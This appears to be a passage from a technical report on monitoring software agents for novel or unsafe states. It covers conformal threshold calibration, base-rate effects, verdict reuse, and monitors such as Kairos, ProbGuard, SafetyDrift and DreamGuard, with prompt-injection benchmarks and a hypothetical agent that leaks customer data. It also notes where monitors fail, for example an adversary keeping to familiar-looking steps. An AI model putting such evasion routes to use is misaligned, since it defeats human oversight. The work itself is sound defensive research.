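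Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker hid instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 47 percent of cases without a defence and in 2.7 percent with Kairos. With Kairos, the agent completed 85.1 percent of the ordinary tasks, about the same as without a monitor. A strict version that refused every uncertain effect stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of the tasks.

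This is direct evidence for treating uncertain cases as unknown instead of dangerous, although "uncertain" here refers to where a value came from, not to how unfamiliar a state is. The comparison removed deferral and the language model together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The tests also used simulated tools, which passed their actions to Kairos through an adapter instead of the virtual machine's real connections.

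Kairos added modest overhead. In ordinary runs, it released 83 percent of the effects without a query, and it used 17.7 percent more tokens overall. In separate measurements of the real connections, the delays were about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request.

On another benchmark, with open-ended tasks under attack, runs that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usual success, but runs that continued past two or more kept only 62 percent. Later steps often depended on an effect that had not yet happened.

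The reasoner may also fail to answer. Kairos treats a failed query as a refusal, and AgentTrust requests a review. Either response is suitable on the file server before the payroll migration begins, but during the migration the monitor should fall back to the old database.

### Reusing a verdict

If the same question comes up again, the monitor can save time by reusing its previous answer, but this is safe only if nothing that could affect the answer has changed. The action, every variable that can influence a protected variable, the monitor's rules and its dependency graph must all be the same as before.

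Suppose a reasoner has approved moving old customer files into a private archive. The monitor can reuse the verdict after the agent deletes some videos, because the videos don't affect who can read the customer files. If an administrator opens the archive to all employees, the old verdict no longer applies. A permission for a single correction to the payroll table also expires when the agent uses it, even if the table later returns to its previous contents.

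Some relevant variables change constantly. The free space on the backup disk might differ by a few bytes at every check, so an exact comparison would never match. The monitor can instead store the condition the verdict depends on, such as "at least 200 gigabytes free", and check that condition again.

AgentTrust uses a different shortcut, which compares the text given to the language model. It first converts the proposed action and the session record into a hash, a short code that changes if any character changes. If the hash matches a stored one that has not expired, AgentTrust returns the old verdict. Otherwise it compares the record block by block with the previous one. If less than 20 percent has changed and all the changes are at the end, the language model receives only the new text and a summary of the last verdict. Any other change leads to a full examination.

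Yang simulated 100 sessions with 50 steps each. AgentTrust never found an exact match, because the record grew at every step. In 88.6 percent of cases it examined only the new text, and overall it saved 87 percent of the tokens. These savings depend on how much text has changed, whereas safety depends on which facts have changed. The file server shows the difference:

| What has changed | AgentTrust's response | Response based on relevant variables |
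|---|---|---|
| An administrator has opened the archive, but the session's text and the proposed action are the same as before. | Reuses the old verdict until it expires | Examines the move again |
| One new line at the end reports that the backup now skips drive E, where the payroll database is. | Examines the new line and a summary | Examines the payroll database's protection again |
| The list of video folders near the start is in a different order. | Examines the full text again | Reuses the old verdict |

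In the second case, the result depends on what the summary includes. If it includes the payroll database's location on drive E, the language model can recognise the danger. If it includes only "the last action was safe", the new line may look unimportant, because the fact that makes it dangerous is in the old text. The last verdict may even have been about a different action.

The monitor could keep most of the savings by storing each verdict with the facts it depends on. It would then check those facts on the server itself and send them to the language model with the new text. If it can't identify which facts matter, it should request a full examination.

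### Adding a judged state to the reference set

Reusing a verdict affects one known situation, but adding a state to the reference set can make many similar states look familiar. Sinha and colleagues suggest learning from the slow reasoner's answers so that harmless anomalies do not trigger it again. Kairos instead applies a favourable verdict only to the effect in question, so a later effect that uses the same untrusted value has to wait again. This limits the damage from a wrong verdict but also contributes to the loss of performance on long tasks.

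Fresh reasoning will sometimes give the wrong verdict. If a harmful unseen state comes up every three and a half days, as estimated earlier, a reasoner that misses 10 percent of these states will wrongly clear about ten a year.

A distance-based detector can spread such an error. Suppose the monitor measures access to the customer folder on a scale from 0, when only the support team's 12 members can open it, to 1, when all 400 employees can. It has no separate rule on who can open the folder, and it treats anything within 0.2 of a recorded state as familiar. The agent gives 128 people access, which is 0.3 on the scale, and the reasoner wrongly clears it. Once that state is added to the reference set, anything up to 0.5, or 206 people, also counts as familiar. If those newly familiar states are added too, the limit rises to 0.7, then 0.9, and soon covers the whole company.

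The monitor can stop this chain by adding a state to its points of comparison only if a reasoner has examined it individually, not if it passed because it resembled an earlier one. The original error would still let through folders with up to 206 readers, but that limit would not rise.

A second check before a state is treated as familiar can also pay for itself. Suppose a harmful state comes up 20 times. If the monitor keeps its first verdict, it has a 10 percent chance of allowing all 20 cases, for an average of two harmful actions. If it checks the state again on the second occasion, and the errors in the two checks are independent, the average falls to 0.29. If the prior probability of harm is 0.001, the second check avoids about $17 of expected damage, while the extra false alarms and the query cost about $9.

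Asking the same language model twice may achieve much less, because it is likely to repeat any mistake when given the same facts. An observed result is a better second check. The payroll database's new location should join the reference set only after a backup report confirms that the table was saved and someone has successfully restored it from the new backup. For other changes, the monitor may have to wait until the end of the month or the next audit to see whether the relevant effect appears.

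The monitor should also record who or what judged each state, which facts supported the judgment, and which later decisions relied on it. If a backup report shows that the payroll table is missing, the monitor can withdraw the faulty record and re-examine any other database allowed onto the same drive because of that record.

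## Setting the alarm threshold and what its guarantee covers

A detector raises an alarm when a state's novelty score exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. With a threshold of 0.2, the distance-based detector described earlier missed the payroll database on its new drive, because that state scored 0.1. A threshold of 0.08 would catch it, but would also flag many more harmless states.

### The ROC curve

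Suppose the file server's designers test this detector on 20 harmful and 1,000 harmless states:

| Threshold | Harmful states flagged | Harmless states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 (100%) | 400 (40%) |
| 0.08 | 19 (95%) | 120 (12%) |
| 0.20 | 14 (70%) | 30 (3%) |
| 0.30 | 8 (40%) | 5 (0.5%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), points out that a monitor can also reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. Where the curve falls below such a line, choosing at random gives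 a higher detection rate than the single threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, such as the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection, which is 12 percent here. Neural network researchers often instead set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. In this report's terms, that share is a miss rate.

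The AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, can be high even when a detector performs poorly at low false-alarm rates. Suppose a detector scores 1 percent of harmless states above every harmful state, and the rest below every harmful state. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless states catches no harmful ones.

### Calibrating on normal states

Designers rarely have enough harmful examples to draw a ROC curve, but they usually have plenty of normal ones. Conformal calibration uses these to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the general method, which works as follows for a novelty detector:

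1. The designers choose a score and fix it, including the reference set it uses.
2. They collect n normal states that played no part in building the score.
3. They calculate the score of each state and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. They choose a false-alarm limit α and set the threshold at the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. The monitor flags a new state if its score exceeds the threshold.

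With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. At most 5 percent of new states drawn in the same way as the old ones will then score above it.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) proves this in a few lines by ranking the new state's score together with the 199 old ones. If the new state is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5 percent. Ties can only lower this probability.

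The method needs at least 1/α − 1 normal states. For α = 0.05 that is 19, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest recorded score. With only 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold has the guarantee. Limiting false alarms to one in 100,000 states would require 99,999 normal states.

The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of 199 states that the designers might have collected. For any one set of independent states, the true rate typically differs from 5 percent by about 1.5 percentage points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops a stricter guarantee, an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds with high probability for the set actually collected. Using it sometimes makes the detector miss more outliers.

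### What exchangeability requires

The ranking argument assumes that the old and new states are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of observing them. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition.

Each state in an agent run depends on the one before, so the designers should calibrate on whole runs rather than individual steps. They could record the highest score in each of 199 runs and set the threshold at the 190th smallest of these scores. At most 5 percent of new runs of the same kind would then raise any false alarm, or about one of the file server's 20 runs a day.

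Cao and Bansal similarly calibrate the upper limit on their search radius from a high percentile of the prediction errors in each run. They acknowledge that the monitor itself can break the assumption, because once it intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration runs. A file-server agent that tries another route after each refusal would likewise produce states that never occurred when it worked without a monitor.

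Even if exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only normal states. It does not limit misses, because the calibration data do not show what score a dangerous state will receive. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that conformal guarantees hold for any score, however bad. A monitor that scored every state at random would flag 5 percent of normal states, as guaranteed, but would miss 95 percent of dangerous ones. This fits the earlier result that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar state from familiar examples alone.

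Errors in the records can also raise the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 199 calibration states come from the weeks when every employee could open the customer folder, and these have the 12 highest scores. They occupy ranks 188 to 199, so the threshold, which is the 190th smallest score, comes from one of them. The monitor would then accept some states in which every employee can open the folder, even though its false-alarm guarantee would still be formally correct.

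### Calibrating on recorded failures

To limit misses instead, designers can calibrate on harmful states. Mootz and colleagues did this in their maze experiment, where the filters refuse an action if its hazard score is at or above the threshold. With n recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of their scores. For 199 hazards and δ = 0.05, that is the tenth smallest. A new hazard then has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring below the threshold, again assuming it is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

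This guarantee also holds for any score, but a poor score typically makes the filter refuse more safe actions. Designers who have data on both normal states and failures can calibrate on each to check whether their score is good enough. Suppose the threshold must be at least 0.20 to keep false alarms to 5 percent, but at most 0.12 to keep misses to 5 percent. No single threshold meets both limits. The monitor could allow actions that score below 0.12, block those above 0.20 and send the rest for fresh reasoning.

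The method needs 19 recorded failures for a 5 percent limit and 99 for a 1 percent limit. No company will allow 99 serious failures, such as the loss of a payroll table, to calibrate a monitor. Most of the failures would therefore have to come from a simulator or a test server, and these may differ from real ones.

The limit also applies to the mixture of failures in the records, not to each kind. In the maze experiment, for example, one filter had a low overall miss rate but often missed the block. Designers can calibrate separately for each kind of hazard if they have enough examples of each. For a kind that has never occurred, n is 0 and the formula gives rank 0, so the only rule certain to meet the limit is to refuse every action that might belong to that kind. Calibration on failures therefore has the same problem as calibration on normal states, because the first database on an uncovered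 drive resembles neither set of records.

### Thresholds that adapt

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method predicts a range for the next value in a sequence, observes the value, and counts an error if it is outside the range. It then adjusts the level α_t used to calculate the next range:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

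Here err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.00475, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.00025. These changes cancel out when one prediction in 20 is wrong.

The average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

whatever the data. The reason is that the level can't drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1. Below 0, the range includes every possible value, so no error can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, the range is empty, so every prediction is an error and the level falls.

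If the file server's monitor starts at α₁ = 0.05 with λ = 0.005, the limit on the difference is 9.6 percentage points after a day of 2,000 steps and about 1 point after ten days. With λ = 0.05, the limit is 1 point after the first day, but the level fluctuates more. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10 percent. The adaptive method stayed close to the target on all 12, while a fixed level failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

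*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the sequence. If every novelty alarm counted as an error, the method would keep the share of alarms near 5 percent regardless of how dangerous the states were. For example, if an agent began moving every database to uncovered drives, the monitor would flag the first few moves, then raise its threshold until alarms became rare again.

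Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, track overestimates of safety instead. Their filter, ACoFi, uses a learned safety value like UNISafe's V. It adjusts its threshold while the robot is working, whereas UNISafe fixes its uncertainty threshold in advance. After each action, ACoFi compares the predicted safety value with one recalculated from the new observation and records how much the prediction overestimated safety. It subtracts a high percentile of these overestimates from the next prediction. If the result is below a small safety margin, ACoFi replaces the task controller with a learned safe one.

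Ignoring the discount factor, suppose the predicted value is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. If the chosen percentile of past overestimates is 0.2, the corrected value is 0.3, which is above the margin, so the action runs. If that percentile rises to 0.6, the corrected value is −0.1, which is below the margin, so the safe controller takes over.

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned safety value was below the margin:

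| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed varies | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering varies | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both vary | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always completed the task. In a harder environment with movable obstacles, unsafe steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with the fixed threshold to 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. But the car reached its goal only about 1.2 times per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 times without one.

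These counts come from the learned safety value, not from collisions, so an error in that value could distort both the filter and its evaluation. The fixed filter used only one threshold, chosen to balance safety and performance. A stricter one might have reduced the difference but worsened task performance.

### One irreversible step

ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, its corrected safety estimate will be too high on no more than a fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It does not prevent a violation at any particular step, and with α = 0.2 it allows errors on up to one step in five.

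They argue that a negative safety value does not make failure inevitable, because the value is only an approximation and the safe controller may still recover. Early errors also make the filter more cautious. With a long history and λ = 0.05, five errors in a row from the starting level of 0.2 are enough to hand control to the safe controller. This is reasonable for a car that has room to turn, but if the file-server agent's first error deletes the payroll table and its only backup, greater caution on the next step can't bring them back. At 2,000 steps a day, an error rate of 5 percent permits 100 errors a day, any of which could be that deletion.

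The method also depends on feedback that reveals the error. In the slippery-zone test described earlier, Cao and Bansal found that ACoFi's recorded overestimate stayed at zero for several steps after the car had sped up, and the car crashed. Both values that ACoFi compares came from the same wrong model, so they matched. Cao and Bansal's own filter applies Gibbs and Candès's rule to the difference between predicted and observed states, which revealed the change.

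Their guarantee also applies only on average, limiting the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the search radius. With the settings for the real robot arm, that limit is 45 percent plus an allowance that shrinks over the run, and it holds with 75 percent probability. An adaptive threshold therefore doesn't remove the need to hold an irreversible action until the monitor has checked it.

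### When harm is rare

Even a detector with excellent error rates can produce mostly false alarms if harmful states are rare. Axelsson analysed this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for systems that detect computer break-ins. If a share p of all steps is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are justified is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 100 of the file server's next 1,000,000 steps are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 percent of harmful steps and 1 percent of harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so just under 1 percent of alarms are true. At 2,000 steps a day, the million steps take 500 days, and the administrator would see about 20 false alarms a day and a true one about every five days.

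Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would remove about 9,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be justified, the monitor could flag only about one harmless state in 10,000. Conformal calibration at that rate needs at least 9,999 exchangeable normal states.

Axelsson's own example was a small computer network with 100,000 events and two break-ins a day. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 58 percent of alarms would be real if the system detected 70 percent of break-ins, and about two-thirds if it detected all of them. With a rate of one in 1,000, at most about 2 percent of alarms would be real. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and factories which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before the share of real alarms falls that low.

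He then compared published test results with the target of one in 100,000. In one study, all the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times the target. Two detectors trained on sequences of system calls, the kind of data Forrest and colleagues had used, came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that the result would generalise. In another evaluation, systems that looked for the signatures of known attacks detected far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them. Axelsson assumed how often break-ins occur, but his conclusion would change only if they were far more common than he assumed.

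The administrator can't tell from the number of alarms how many are justified. If the 9,999 expected false alarms occur independently, their number varies by about 100 in either direction, as much as the number of true alarms. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops upper limits on the share of false alarms among all alarms, valid for every threshold at once. The monitor counts all alarms, so the method only has to find an upper limit on the number of normal states among them. With so few harmful states, however, any valid limit on the share of false alarms would usually have to be close to 100 percent.

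Another way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to wait for further signals before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies. Waiting suits cases where an intruder leaves several traces, but if the action is an irreversible deletion, the monitor has to pause it while waiting.

### Adding the question about protected variables

Most novelty alarms on the file server come from states that can't affect a protected variable, such as meeting notes in a new file type. The monitor can therefore follow each alarm with dependency analysis and drop the alarm if the answer is "cannot affect". "Can affect" and "unknown" leave it in place. For the same million steps, the results might be:

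| Check after a novelty alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| Clears 95% of harmless states and no harmful ones | 500 | 99 | 17% |
| Clears 99% of harmless states and no harmful ones | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Clears 95% of harmless states and 5% of harmful ones | 500 | 94 | 16% |

In the second row, the administrator sees one false alarm a day instead of 20. The last row has almost the same share of justified alarms, so anyone who judged the monitor by its alarms alone would hardly notice that the number of missed harmful states rises from one to about six.

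At the earlier costs of $10 for a needless block and $10,000 for a lost payroll table, removing 9,499 false alarms saves about $95,000. Each percentage point of harmful states that the check wrongly clears costs about $9,900. The check therefore pays for itself only if it clears fewer than about 9.6 percent of the harmful states it examines.

The designers would need to test the check on harmful cases. If it made no mistakes in 30 independent tests, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such cases was below 10 percent, provided that future cases resembled the tests. That assumption is doubtful for novel states, because they are the most likely to involve a dependency missing from the graph.

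If dependency analysis runs only after a novelty alarm, it can remove alarms but never add any. Familiar but dangerous states, such as the open customer folder, still need a separate rule on protected variables. Any false alarms from that rule add to the total.

Designers could instead compute the novelty score only from variables that can influence a protected one. If they then recalibrated the threshold at the same α, about the same share of normal states would set off an alarm. This would improve detection of relevant changes, but reducing false alarms would still require a lower α.

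## Novelty detection in the monitoring of software agents

A threshold calibrated on old runs works as intended only if new runs resemble them. A software agent's runs can change overnight when someone gives it a new task. Suppose the file-server agent has tidied folders for six months. On Monday, with the support team's approval, the marketing department asks it to export the customer addresses for a mailing. On Tuesday, while removing duplicate photos, the agent exports the same addresses, although nobody asked for them.

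Whether these exports are normal depends on what the monitor compares them with:

| Meaning of "normal" | Monday's export | Tuesday's export |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has done it before | Novel | Familiar, because of Monday |
| The agent has done it before in this kind of task | No earlier mailings to compare with | Novel |
| It serves the user's request | Normal | Not normal |
| The written rules allow it | Allowed, if the monitor has a record of the approval | Forbidden |

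A detector that compares each action with all earlier runs gets both days wrong. Keeping separate records for each kind of task would catch Tuesday's export, but the first task of a new kind would have no earlier records to compare against. Comparing the action with the user's request gives the right answer on both days, but this no longer measures novelty. A person or a language model has to judge whether the action serves the request, and that judgement can be wrong.

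Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described a similar problem for computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Ordinary traffic varies so much that a detector struggles to learn what is normal, and an unusual event is often harmless. They gave this as part of the reason few network operators used detectors that learn normal behaviour, despite years of research on them.

### How repetitive agents are

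Forrest and colleagues monitored a mail program in 1996, and its records soon stopped growing because the program had only one job. Agents do many jobs, but their runs are also fairly repetitive, at least when the monitor records only the kind of activity at each step. *Automata from Agent Traces* covers twelve public collections of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The automaton for each collection has between 7 and 43 states. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow every run of each model. The tools and tasks therefore seem to affect the order of activities more than the choice of language model does.

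The paper also gives a formula for how many runs the records need. Suppose r different pairs of consecutive activities are normal, and each occurs in a run with a probability of at least p. If the runs are independent, the records contain every pair with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

runs. With 50 normal pairs, p = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the file server needs 691 runs, or about 35 days at 20 runs a day. A pair that occurs in only one run in 1,000 would need ten times as long. The automaton also drops most pairs that have occurred only once, so a rare but legitimate step can still look new.

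The experiments then tested two uses of the same novelty measure, the share of a run that the automaton can follow before it reaches an unknown step. This share perfectly distinguished runs of one collection from runs of another (AUROC 1.0), but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a coding agent and a customer-service agent use different tools. The share was no better than guessing at predicting whether an agent would fail at its task (AUROC about 0.5). The researchers had built each automaton from both failed and successful runs, so it could follow both kinds almost to the end.

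A finer measure is the surprise of each step, −log₂ P, where P is the step's estimated probability given the activity before it. A step with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. The researchers combined a run's average and highest surprise with other features, such as error rates and message length, and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures. Its AUROC reached 0.94 on one collection of customer-service tasks, 0.80 on a collection of coding tasks, and 0.89 on the only collection with safety labels. Unusual steps can therefore help predict failure, but the classifier needed labelled failures to learn which unusual behaviour mattered.

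The paper's monitor for running agents is less convincing. It uses two simple rules, based on how often a coding agent loops and how many different states it visits. On average, it raised the alarm about a third of the way through a run. It caught 95.5 percent of the failing runs, and 85.9 percent of its alarms were correct. But 84.3 percent of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. These figures imply that the monitor flagged roughly five out of six successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of correct alarms, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 for flagging every run.

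### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, whose smoothing formula came up earlier, uses recorded runs to estimate whether an agent will reach a state that someone has already defined as unsafe. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The rule is that it must not be away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard applies the rule as follows:

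1. The designers choose yes-or-no features, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. They mark the combination that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. They record runs of the robot and convert each step into these features.
3. ProbGuard counts how often each combination follows another. In the example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, or 16.8 percent. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
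4. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance that the robot will never reach the unsafe state.
5. During a run, it looks up this chance for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

Step 4 works backwards from the outcomes. Suppose the payroll database is on a drive outside the backup. Each hour, there is a 60 percent chance that the agent moves it back for good, a 30 percent chance that nothing happens and a 10 percent chance that the nightly backup runs without it. The probability of staying safe, x, is then 0.6 + 0.3x, so x ≈ 0.857. ProbGuard would intervene with θ = 0.9 but not with θ = 0.7.

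Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention on simulated household tasks. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, naming the rule, the current state and the risky step, so that the agent could change its plan. The last column below divides the number of completed tasks lost by the number of unsafe runs prevented:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
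|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent, but it lost 1.29 completed tasks for every unsafe run it prevented. This was only slightly more selective than stopping runs at random, which would lose 1.46. Warning the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the completed tasks. Much of the warning's advantage probably comes from the agent's ability to correct its plan, since both versions used the same predictions and threshold.

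Choosing a threshold was also difficult in simulated driving. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios its warning came less than a second before the violation. At θ = 0.7, it warned more than 13 seconds ahead in six of the seven, but it flagged every safe run.

Each model came from only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving to get estimates within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. The household tasks, for which they wanted a stronger guarantee, would need 530 to about 100,000 runs. They also warn that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of features.

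ProbGuard has no separate test for unfamiliar states, and its description does not fully specify how it treats them. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a more cautious design for autonomous systems such as aircraft. Its monitor stores a range for each probability, along with a measure of how much data supports it, and calculates the highest risk that the ranges allow. For a state that the file-server agent has left 95 times without harm, the earlier range of 0 to 3.1 percent would give a risk of 3.1 percent. For a state with no records and a starting range of 0 to 100 percent, the risk would be 100 percent, so the missing data would trigger an alarm.

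This makes the default verdict explicit but treats every state without records as dangerous. The method also assumes that the designers know all the states and the possible transitions between them. A new type of drive not in the description would have no range.

### Familiar steps that add up to harm

An agent can cause harm without taking any unusual step. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that summarises customer feedback for a team. It searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the message leaks raw customer data.

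Their monitor, SafetyDrift, follows three features of the run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale of five levels from none to passwords and other credentials;
- the most powerful tool it has used, on a scale of four levels from reading files to sending data over a network;
- whether its actions are fully, partly or not at all reversible.

The first two can only rise during a run, so if the agent reads a customer email and then renames ten photos, the monitor still has a record that the agent read the email. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and twelve rules sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, access to sensitive data combined with irreversible network use counts as a violation.

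Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks with simulated files and tools. Fixed rules labelled 85 percent of the steps, and a language model labelled the other 15 percent because they involved tools or files that the rules did not cover. This method applied fresh reasoning to unfamiliar steps, but it identified them by checking whether a rule existed, not by measuring how unusual they were.

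The labelled runs show how quickly risk can grow. An agent at the mild level had a 13 percent chance of a violation on its next step, a 13 percent chance of moving to the elevated level and a 74 percent chance of staying where it was. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation was 7 percent per step. The chance of a violation within two steps from the mild level is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

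or 23.5 percent. Within five steps, it was 46.3 percent. If the agent kept going forever, the model would eventually predict a violation from every state, because the risk level can never fall. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore use the risk over the next few steps, and they calculate it separately for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
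| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85% from the mild level, 97% from the elevated level |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56 to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | below 5% |
| Finding and fixing errors in code | 67 | 3% | below 5% |

Every communication task recorded in this table ended in a violation, so a novelty detector that used those runs as its reference set would treat leaking customer data as normal. It might flag the first agent that removed the data before sending its email. An adversary can also deliberately keep to steps that look familiar to avoid being flagged.

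On 72 test runs, SafetyDrift caught 94.7 percent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe runs. A language model that evaluated each step separately caught 52.6 percent and raised false alarms on 38.2 percent. When it was also given the previous three actions, it flagged more safe and unsafe runs, catching 57.9 percent of the violations and raising false alarms on 47.1 percent of the safe runs.

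The test set was small, with 38 runs that contained a violation and 34 that did not. SafetyDrift missed two violations and raised four false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 5 to 27 percent.

The large differences between the kinds of task are a more serious problem. Over the 357 runs, a monitor that ignored every step and flagged all communication and data-handling tasks would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). SafetyDrift, which is told the kind of task in advance, has almost the same rates. The test therefore gives little evidence that following the steps improved detection. Following them may still be useful for timing, because SafetyDrift lets the agent work until the risk rises.

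The labels are also rough. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading customer data, but it does not check the email's contents. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the agent may have correctly removed the private details from some messages counted as "violations". The test cannot reveal such errors because its labels use the same risk levels as the monitor.

The reported delay is less than 0.001 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for looking up a stored probability. But a language model labels 15 percent of the steps. If it takes about as long as the language model in the paper's comparison, 588 milliseconds, the average delay would be about 88 milliseconds per step.

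For the file server, the most useful part of SafetyDrift is its memory of earlier steps. If the state includes whether the agent has read customer data during this run, the monitor can check any outgoing message for that data, whether the combination is new or familiar.

### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) replaces the hand-written risk levels with a learned world model. The model compresses the run so far into a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how the proposed action will change it. From the predicted state, DreamGuard calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The hazard score estimates whether the action would cause harm directly, and the prefix score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

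Early signs of trouble are often weak, so DreamGuard also keeps two averages of the prefix score. One gives older steps gradually less weight, and the other covers only the most recent steps. It then combines the averages with the hazard score in a "noisy-or", which is high if any of the three is high. If all three have full weight, a hazard score of 0.1 and averages of 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined risk of

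1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.62

DreamGuard gives one of three verdicts:

- **Block** if the hazard score reaches its threshold.
- **Hold** if the hazard score is below its threshold but the combined risk reaches a second one. The action does not run, and the agent's system responds cautiously, for example by asking for a review.
- **Pass** otherwise.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on the highest score in each safe run, so the false-alarm limit applies per run. If there are too few safe runs for the chosen limit, DreamGuard uses the highest recorded score. The guarantee then no longer holds, as the 18-state example showed.

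They trained and calibrated DreamGuard only on SafetyDrift's runs and then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain attacks and immediate hazards:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, separate test runs | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

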